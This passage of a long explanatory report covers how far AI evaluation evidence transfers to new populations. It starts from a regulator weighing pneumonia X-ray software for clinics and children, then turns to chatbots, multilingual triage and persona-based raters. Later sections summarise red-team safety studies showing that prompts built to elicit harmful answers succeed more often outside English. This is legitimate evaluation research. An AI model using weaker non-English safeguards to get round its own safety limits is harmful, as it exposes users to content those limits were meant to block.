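The reviewer asks whether the measured variables block every path from the remaining nodes to the quantity in the claim. Pearl and Bareinboim's test for an S-admissible set checks this for treatment effects, and Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm checks it for predictions. The answer can differ between performance measures, as it does for calibration and discrimination when only the case-mix changes. Van Amsterdam notes that if the place also affects the findings directly, data from the observed places support no conclusion about discrimination or calibration in a new place.

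As the last check before asking for new evidence, the reviewer applies the positivity condition of Steingrimsson and colleagues by listing any kinds of people who are in the target population but missing from the source. No formula can make up for their absence.

### Which evidence for which difference

Castro and colleagues list several ways two sets of images can differ and say which of these differences an analyst can correct. The table adds to their list the evidence a regulator might request.

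| What may differ | Cheapest adequate evidence | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Local prevalence figures | Severity differs as well |
| Mix of mild and severe cases | Counts from a disease registry | The source lacks one kind of case, or "mild" has another meaning locally |
| Equipment | A survey of local machines, with bench tests or paired images for types the source lacks | The new images look different in ways that change the software's answers |
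| Anatomy, or how the disease looks | Labelled cases from the group | |
| Labelling practice | One panel re-labels a sample from both places | The panel sees only the images and misses what they don't show |

Prevalence figures are easy to obtain, but a claim can depend heavily on them. Suppose the regulator also required at least half of the flagged patients to have pneumonia, as in the FDA's specimen. Software with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 90% would fail that requirement wherever fewer than about 11.5% of the patients X-rayed had pneumonia.

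For an unfamiliar type of machine, the company could X-ray the same patients on both the old type and the new. If the software gave the same answer on both images for all of 100 pneumonia patients, the 95% interval for the rate of changed answers would run from zero to about 4%. An ethics committee would have to accept the small extra dose of radiation. Edited images avoid that extra dose. *RadEdit* (2023) uses an image-editing model to stress-test medical imaging software for changes in scanners, anatomy and how a disease appears. Like other synthetic images, edited images are better at finding failures than at ruling them out.

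When the disease itself looks different in the absent population, Castro and colleagues say that analysts cannot correct for this without strong assumptions about the form of the difference. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) discuss groups whose disease looks different because of factors such as breast density, or because doctors refer them for scans at a later stage. They say it is unclear whether differences that come from unequal care have any general remedy apart from collecting better data.

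Labels can also differ between groups within one dataset. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports less accurately when the reports are in some languages. Having a panel re-label a few hundred images would reveal this.

### The request for adults

The company's diagram for adults at the clinics has selection nodes on severity and on the X-ray machine. The hospital data include mild and severe cases, and old and new machines, so the company can make a projection with a registry's count of severe cases and a survey of the clinics' equipment, without new images.

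Suppose the registry again gives 40% severe, and the survey shows that a fifth of the clinics' mild cases come from old machines. The software then catches 66% of mild cases there (80% of 70 plus 20% of 50). Its sensitivity for adults is 77.6%:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 66% = 77.6%

If the hospital test had 1,000 cases, only 200 of them mild, the lower end of the 95% interval would be just under 74%, below the 75% threshold. About 480 mild cases would raise it to 75%, and the company could look for the extra 280 in hospital archives. A direct test at the clinics that gave the same 77.6% would need about 1,070 confirmed cases to reach the same lower limit, so here the diagram saves the company a lot of work.

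The saving depends on assumptions with little margin for error. The estimate drops below 75% if the software catches fewer than about 62% of the clinics' mild cases, or if fewer than 31% of their cases are severe. Registries miss mild cases, so the severe share could well be below 31%.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) takes a strict view of such evidence in drug research. It describes an HIV trial in which a drug combination raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points. When statisticians transported the result to a wider American population, the gain shrank to 10 points. The paper would count such an analysis only as supportive evidence, even if the researchers had fixed every choice in advance, because nobody can test the key assumption.

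A regulator who agreed could ask for a small check before approval. The software would run at the clinics without showing its results to staff until doctors had confirmed 50 adult cases. If the projection of 77.6% were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of the software catching 31 or fewer of the 50, so a result that low would discredit the projection. A better result wouldn't prove the projection, because 50 cases can't distinguish 78% from 73%, but it would rule out a gross failure like that of the sepsis models, whose scores halved at a new hospital.

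### The request for children

Age changes the X-ray directly. Even among adults, Jones and Glocker trained models to tell patients under 60 from older ones, with an AUC of 0.92 on one large set of chest X-rays and 0.93 on another. That alone doesn't show that disease-detection software makes more errors in one age group, because the signs of age may lie outside the features that reveal disease. Children's chests differ from adults' in more ways, so the company's diagram needs an arrow from age to the image. Registry counts and equipment surveys can't measure that effect, so the company needs labelled X-rays of children.

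How many depends on the margin by which the software passes. Suppose it catches 43 of 50 children's cases, or 86%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 43 of 50, the interval runs from about 74% to 93%, so the software fails because the lower end is below the 75% threshold. If it caught 85 of 100, a slightly smaller share, the interval would run from about 77% to 91% and the software would pass.

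The table shows the fewest cases the software must catch for the lower end to reach 75%, and its chance of catching that many at three values of its true sensitivity.

| Children's cases tested | Fewest it must catch | Chance of passing if truly 80% | If truly 85% | If truly 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 10% | 36% | 77% |
| 100 | 84 | 19% | 67% | 98% |
| 200 | 163 | 33% | 93% | over 99% |
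| 400 | 317 | 67% | over 99% | over 99% |

Fifty cases are enough only for software that far exceeds the threshold. A company that expects 85% sensitivity should plan for 130 or more, which would give it about an 80% chance of passing. If one in ten of the children X-rayed at the clinics has pneumonia, finding that many cases would take about 1,300 X-rays. The X-rays of children without pneumonia would also be used to estimate specificity.

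These numbers assume that the cases are independent. If they all came from two clinics, they would share machines and staff, and the true uncertainty would be greater. The software's performance may also vary with age. Suppose the 100 cases were 70 teenagers, of whom the software caught 65, and 30 younger children, of whom it caught 20. The total is still 85, but the software caught only two-thirds of the younger children. If the label is to cover them, the regulator should apply the threshold to each age band and ask for enough cases in each.

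The company and the regulator also have to set the number of cases and the pass mark before testing, as Mukundan and colleagues recommend where feasible. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 75% would pass a 50-case test about 2% of the time. A company that ran five such tests and submitted the best result would have a 9% chance of passing.

### Choosing a decision

The regulator can grant full approval, approve a narrower label, approve on condition of a follow-up study, or refuse. Full approval suits a claim that passes under every diagram the reviewer finds credible and whose source data cover the whole target population. If the claim passes for only some groups, the label should name those groups.

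Conditional approval is harder to justify. Mukundan and colleagues ask assessors to consider whether anybody would detect an error and whether its consequences are reversible. Pneumonia software is a better candidate for conditional approval if a doctor also examines the patient than if it sends patients home unseen. The condition should be a question that the follow-up can answer in a reasonable time. If the clinics together confirm 100 adult cases a month, they would reach 1,070 cases in about eleven months.

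On the evidence supposed here, the adult claim would qualify for conditional approval after the 50-case check. The regulator would refuse the claim for children until the company had tested the software on them. The adult label should then limit actual use, since Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit written only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use a system. The software could read the patient's date of birth and block analysis of a child's X-ray.

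Approval should also lapse if an assumption fails. Under the Validity Case, evidence that contradicts a claim leads to suspension of the affected use and a review of past decisions. If a later survey showed that half of the clinics' mild cases came from old machines, the projection would fall to 74%, and the regulator would already know which assumption had failed.

### Would local validation be simpler?

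Some researchers would skip the inference and test each model where doctors use it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that developers tend to choose external test data because the data are available, and that a single model tested on a few datasets is unlikely to work well everywhere. If a model for predicting hospital readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want an explanation.

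Under one proposal, every site would validate a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. A site would first test the model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its output and comparing it with patients' confirmed diagnoses. The site could then adjust the model to its own patients. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for this kind of testing.

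Unlike a diagram, local validation needs no untestable assumption about the new population, and it can detect changes over time. It also shows how staff respond to the software, which a projection of sensitivity leaves out. If the clinics have enough X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, the company should test the software on those and use the diagram only to decide which patients to include.

But many sites are too small. A clinic with 30 pneumonia cases a year might find that the software caught 23 of them, which gives an interval for sensitivity from 59% to 88%. Only two or three of those cases might be infants. Pooling results across clinics helps, though somebody has to organise it and the clinics need a common way of confirming diagnoses. Hospitals may not be ready for the work either. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found that model evaluation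 and validation were among the least discussed topics in the literature on how health systems govern AI.

Testing after staff have started to use the software has a further problem, because its flags can influence the diagnoses it is tested against. *From bedside to bench* agrees that external validation must be repeated as populations and care change, but warns that validation after deployment brings its own challenges. Suppose the software flags 78 of 100 patients with pneumonia, and doctors confirm them all. Doctors look less closely at the 22 it missed and find only 10. The clinic's records then show 88 cases, 78 of them flagged, which gives a sensitivity of 89% instead of 78%. Silent mode avoids this because doctors don't see the flags.

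The replies to Youssef and colleagues mostly try to combine the two kinds of test. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching validation to the intended scope of use. A single hospital can rely on local and silent testing, while a developer who claims that a model works elsewhere needs external validation. A company that wants national approval makes the wider claim. The regulator must decide before most sites have data, and the diagram can help choose which sites to test first. For the pneumonia software, these should include clinics with old machines and many mild cases, where the projection is most likely to fail.

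### Convenient diagrams

Statistical checks won't always detect that a company has left an inconvenient arrow out of its diagram. Jones and colleagues give three pairs of clinical examples in which the two causal structures can't be told apart from the data alone, although one calls for correction and the other doesn't. For example, a disease may appear more often in one group because that group is at higher risk, or because other groups have worse access to the clinic that supplied the data.

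If every variable has a node by default, the company has to write down a reason for each node it leaves out. The regulator can also require the diagram before the study. Pearl and Bareinboim's criteria apply before anyone has seen data, so a reviewer and the company could agree on which differences matter while the results are unknown. The company could then forecast its software's sensitivity at one more hospital and test it there. If the forecast missed by more than chance would explain, that would point to a missing node.

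Publishing the diagram would help most, because a radiographer who knows the clinics' machines could spot an error that a reviewer missed. The diagram describes patients, equipment and labelling and needs no details of the model, which answers companies that may object to revealing trade secrets.

### Reviewers and disagreeing experts

Few reviewers have learned the rules for reading these diagrams, and they also need to know the disease and the equipment. Mukundan and colleagues say that reviewers need domain competence, access to the evidence, independence and resources, and that a completed template gives no assurance by itself. A causal diagram, however neat, could easily become a template of this kind.

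The regulator could reduce the work by publishing a reference diagram for each common type of product. Radiologists, physicists and statisticians would draw the one for chest X-ray software, perhaps starting from the general diagram of Castro and colleagues, and each developer would explain where its own diagram differed from the reference. The regulator would have to revise the reference as it learned of failures, because any arrow missing from it would also be missing from every application that copied it.

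Experts will still disagree. One radiologist may think that mild pneumonia looks the same in clinics and hospitals, while another thinks that clinic cases are fainter and that the software would catch only 60% of them. The first view gives a sensitivity of 77.6% for adults and the second gives 74%. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same decision is justified under each credible possibility. Here it isn't, because the software passes only on the first view, and choosing the more favorable view wouldn't settle the matter. But the regulator knows what the follow-up has to measure, and can ask for more mild cases than a random sample would contain. If the second radiologist had put the figure at 63%, the software would have passed on both views and the disagreement would not have mattered.

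### Groups that stand for many causes

The FDA draft suggests evaluating whether a device similarly benefits groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. A category such as race is hard to place in a causal diagram because it stands for many things. A developer who draws an arrow from race to the image still doesn't know what to measure.

The remedy is to replace the category with the ways it could affect the result. Suppose the clinics serve a community of recent immigrants whom the hospital test left out. They may see a doctor later, so more of their cases are severe. More of them may have scars from old tuberculosis, which software could mistake for pneumonia, and their records may be in another language. A registry can supply the mix of mild and severe cases. The company can look for patients with similar scars in its hospital data, and a panel can re-label a sample of the records.

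Splitting the category also shows which results might not last. If 70% of the community's cases are severe, the software would catch about 86% of all cases (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 65). If a new programme brought people to the clinics earlier and the severe share fell to 40%, the software would catch 77%. Jones and colleagues call a pathway unfair if it would not exist in an unbiased setting, and the 86% figure depends on such a pathway.

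A list of routes may be incomplete, which is the best reason not to rely on the diagram alone for such groups. Software can also learn to treat a group differently without anybody intending it. Jones and Glocker could predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient was white, with an AUC of at least 0.93. In another experiment, they imitated under-diagnosis by changing a quarter of one group's positive training labels to negative. The models got worse for that group mainly where the images made group membership easy to recognise, as chest X-rays do. A developer unaware of the under-diagnosis would have drawn no arrow for it. The regulator should therefore ask for some labelled cases from the community itself, with labels that don't come from the same records. Fifty cases would be enough to reveal a gross failure, but too few to certify that the software meets the threshold in that group.

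## Does this reasoning work for general-purpose AI models?

The pneumonia software takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so a reviewer can list what might differ between hospitals and clinics. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, answers almost anything a user types. It might explain a blood test to a patient in Lagos and draft a letter for a lawyer in Lisbon. It has no single outcome to measure, and its target population is everyone with access to it.

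The pneumonia company needed to know the clinics' mix of cases to reweight its results. For a chatbot, the cases are conversations, and nobody knows how common each kind will be. The mix also depends on the model, whereas the pneumonia software did not affect who fell ill. Users choose their next question after reading the last answer, and they bring more problems to a model that handled earlier ones well.

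Mukundan and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual evidence. Being able to write down a probability distribution over conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. They conclude that an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, doesn't guarantee performance in open-ended use unless somebody can justify the assumptions connecting the two.

A good score can also fail to carry over because of how people use the model. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people working through ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their ordinary resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out information, some models misread what users wrote, and users didn't always follow good advice. A benchmark tests only how the model answers a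 given question, not how users write their questions or what they decide after reading the answers.

Developers also replace general-purpose models often, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. The pneumonia company, by contrast, could rule out a selection node on the software's flag because every clinic would run the same version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of what people achieve with AI, recommends that each study state the population, task, setting and AI implementation to which its findings apply. It warns that a developer may update the model during a trial, and that people in the control group may use AI anyway.

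Published scores rarely include enough detail to follow this advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items in the paper's reporting scheme. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A regulator may therefore be unsure of the original score even before trying to transport it to a new population.

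### How far benchmark prompts are from real queries

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured how much two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from real use. Both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from a large public collection of chatbot conversations, using one similarity measure based on shared words and another based on a neural network's representation of meaning.

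| Comparison | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Part of this gap is expected, because prompts on any one subject would be more similar to each other than to queries on every subject.

Kaur adds a more important caveat. The real queries come from ordinary use, while the benchmark designers meant to imitate people who want to cause harm, so the benchmarks could be far from ordinary traffic and close to malicious traffic. Kaur makes no claim about how close they are to malicious traffic and knows of no large public collection of real malicious requests that could settle it. The measurement shows only that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary users.

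Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts. With 95% confidence, its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. If such prompts make up a fifth of the model's traffic, and we assume nothing about the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to about 80%. As with the clinics' children, the interval is about as wide as the untested share. The upper figure is implausible, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the benchmark.

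A longer benchmark of the same kind helps detect rare failures, which is a different problem. A model that gives one harmful answer in a thousand has a 59% chance of giving none on 520 prompts, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance down to 5%. The number needed is higher if the writers produced prompts in batches from templates, because answers within a batch tend to go wrong together. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, Kaur's formula makes 520 prompts worth about 274 independent ones. None of these extra prompts would provide evidence about the other four-fifths of the traffic.

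### Triage in one language

Mukundan and colleagues think a defensible distribution may exist for a bounded workflow. They want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions covered, and evidence linking the tests to those limits. For broader uses, tests on chosen scenarios support only narrower claims.

Sorting messages from pregnant women and new mothers is a bounded use of this kind. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) worked with an Indian charity that receives such messages on WhatsApp. A model has to label each one as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The researchers used 3,153 real messages in English, five Indian languages and Nepali, and people supplied the correct labels.

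The sample revealed a difference that benchmarks mostly omit. Users typed 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in the Roman alphabet instead of the language's own script. Averaged over the four best models, the share of non-emergencies labelled correctly was 83.4% in native script and 67.4% in Roman script. Script can then play the part that severity played for the pneumonia software. For a service with the Hindi mix, the projection is:

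0.17 × 83.4% + 0.83 × 67.4% = 70.1%

A developer who had tested only native script would have expected 83%. The projection assumes that the two rates, which are averages over all the languages, hold for Hindi. That is doubtful, since the loss from Roman script varied a great deal between languages and was largest in Nepali. The results for emergencies are more worrying than the projection. The models recognised only 67% of emergencies in native script and 65% in Roman script, so they would fail a 75% threshold in either.

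People who type in Roman letters might simply have different medical problems. To check this, Khullar and colleagues translated 453 English prompts into both scripts, keeping the medical content the same. Scores on a combined measure of accuracy were still 5.4 points lower on average in Roman script. Converting the real Roman messages into native script before triage recovered most or all of the loss in the two models they tried. Script itself therefore affects the label, and a developer can largely remove the effect this way.

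*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that narrows the claim further. The language model only extracts symptoms from the message, and rules that clinicians can edit determine whether it is an emergency. A reviewer can read the rules, and the same list of symptoms gives the same result in every language. Only the model's extraction of symptoms still has to be tested in each language.

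A model that gives the advice itself can also vary that advice with the prompt's language and stated location. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi, though it rated the severity almost identically. Japanese prompts translated back into English gave roughly the English rate, so poor translation was not the cause. Adding a Tokyo location to the English prompt lowered the rate to 6.7%, while adding a US location to prompts in other languages raised it by up to 77 percentage points.

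The model seems to guess the user's country from the language and base its advice on that guess, so a Japanese speaker in Chicago might get advice meant for Japan. A claim about "Japanese speakers" would therefore need to specify where they live. Wong tested one model on one set of symptoms. With 30 runs per condition, the 30% has an interval from about 17% to 48%, but zero out of 30 in Japanese is still hard to attribute to chance.

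### What tested languages predict about untested ones

Good medical advice can differ between regions because illnesses, drugs and services differ. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) avoided this complication in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* by using school mathematics, where the right answer is the same everywhere. They wrote matching problems in 15 languages and tested a range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

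Their statistical model treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms. Some describe the AI model, such as its size and whether it reasons at length before answering. Others describe the language, mainly how much web text exists in it and how far its grammar is from that of English. The rest account for the difficulty of each problem and for variation that the features don't explain. The amount of web text mattered about three times as much as grammatical distance from English. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English.

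The method predicted a model's score to within 6.0 percentage points for a language left out of the fitting. Adding results from ten problem templates in that language cut the error to 4.19 points. This is the clearest case of researchers forecasting a score for an untested language and then checking it, and the forecast was fairly accurate. But an error of 6 points is larger than the margin by which the pneumonia software passed or failed at the clinics.

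The method also explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to a given model in a given language. A regulator can use it to predict that Marathi will be harder than Danish for most models. It is much weaker at showing that one company's model is unusually weak in Marathi, which the regulator needs to know when approving that model.

*HealMed* (2026) reports the accuracy of 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. On average, the models were less accurate in each of the other eight languages than in English. The best open-weight model scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more text available. Models specialised for medicine were not reliably more consistent across languages.

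Safety is harder to predict from ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports tests of ten leading models in ten languages, measuring general knowledge and how often prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded. Five of the languages show the pattern:

| Language | General knowledge | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.2% | 34.5% |
| Spanish | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| German | 86.2% | 43.9% |
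| French | 86.0% | 43.6% |
| Japanese | 85.8% | 47.9% |

Models do 1.5 points worse in Spanish than in English on knowledge and 14 points worse on safety. Across all 100 combinations of model and language, knowledge and harmful answers had a correlation of −0.47. Removing each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03. A model that scored unusually high on knowledge in a language was no safer in that language than expected. The prompts were written for particular countries, so the results can't separate the effect of language from that of country.

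*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts. An English-only test would have supported the claim that its rate of unsafe answers was below about 4%. The same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. An automatic classifier judged which answers were unsafe, and nobody checked whether it made more mistakes in some languages than in others.

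*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts, and fluent speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable.

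Safeguards were generally weaker outside English, as commonly expected. One model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time on average and the other 74%, and every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. But the models protected private information less well in English than in other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in the same category of harm, so a regulator could have inferred little about one model's behavior in that language from the other's. Vij and colleagues caution that they ran most tests once and had few judges for each language.

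Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Cantonese prompts followed Hong Kong usage, but the judges applied the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some supposedly malicious requests no longer counted as malicious. A diagram for this test would need a selection node on the label. Another model, used as an automatic judge, disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Disagreements that large could hide or create most of the gaps between languages, so the 9.3% for Llama is uncertain too.

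The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates from February 2025, but the full report came out in 2026, after developers had released newer models.

### Simulated raters

Human judges are expensive, and those available may not resemble the users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines a limited set of human ratings with ratings from personas, which are language models told to answer as a person of a certain age, sex or background would.

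Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers its users would consider safe. Half the users are over 60, but only a tenth of its paid raters are. If younger people consider 80% of the answers safe and older people 60%, the true figure is 70%, but the raters' simple average is 78%.

The company first trains a model to predict human ratings, with the persona's rating as one of its inputs. Suppose the model predicts 80% for younger people and 70% for older ones. Half of the users are older, so the average prediction over the users is 75%. The company then compares the predictions with the real ratings and finds that they are right for younger raters and 10 points too high for older ones. Older people are only a tenth of the raters, so each older rater counts five times. The correction is 0.1 × 5 × (−10) = −5 points, which brings the estimate to 70%.

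The method also allows for raters who drop out. If half the older raters stopped before finishing, each remaining one would count ten times, and the correction would still be −5 points. Like other doubly robust estimates, this one tolerates a poor prediction model or poor weights, but not both. More exactly, the product of the two errors must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size, so neither error has to be very small alone. Bad personas make the predictions worse but don't by themselves make the estimate wrong.

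For this, Guerdan and colleagues need conditional transportability and positivity to hold for both the content and the raters. They also need each kind of rater to have some chance of finishing, and those who give up to be like those who finish, once their characteristics and the content are taken into account.

They tested the method on three datasets for which they knew the right answer, one of them artificial. PRISM used 1,000 real conversations, with ratings from GPT-5 in place of human ones. DICES used 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. In the last two, the raters' characteristics and the conversations differed between source and target. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true average rating.

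| Method | Artificial | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which combines both but assumes representative raters | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned in one step | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last row is far better than the rest, though it still fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. The row above it shows how much the results depend on the weights. The weights are hard to estimate from text, and dividing one uncertain estimate by another made them unstable. Persona quality also mattered. Intervals were reliable on both PRISM and DICES when persona and human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65, but in tests with real personas the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o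 Mini.

The researchers created the differences between source and target themselves, so conditional transportability was not in serious doubt. It would be if the raters were American and the users Kenyan, because people of the same age and education in the two countries may disagree about what is offensive or dangerous.

The method can't make up for a group missing from the data either. If the invented company had no raters over 60, it would have no measured errors with which to correct its estimate for them, so the estimate would stay at 75%. A developer who asked a persona to rate answers as a Telugu speaker would have the same problem without ratings from real Telugu speakers. The persona's ratings would have the same weakness as X-rays of children from an image generator trained only on adults.
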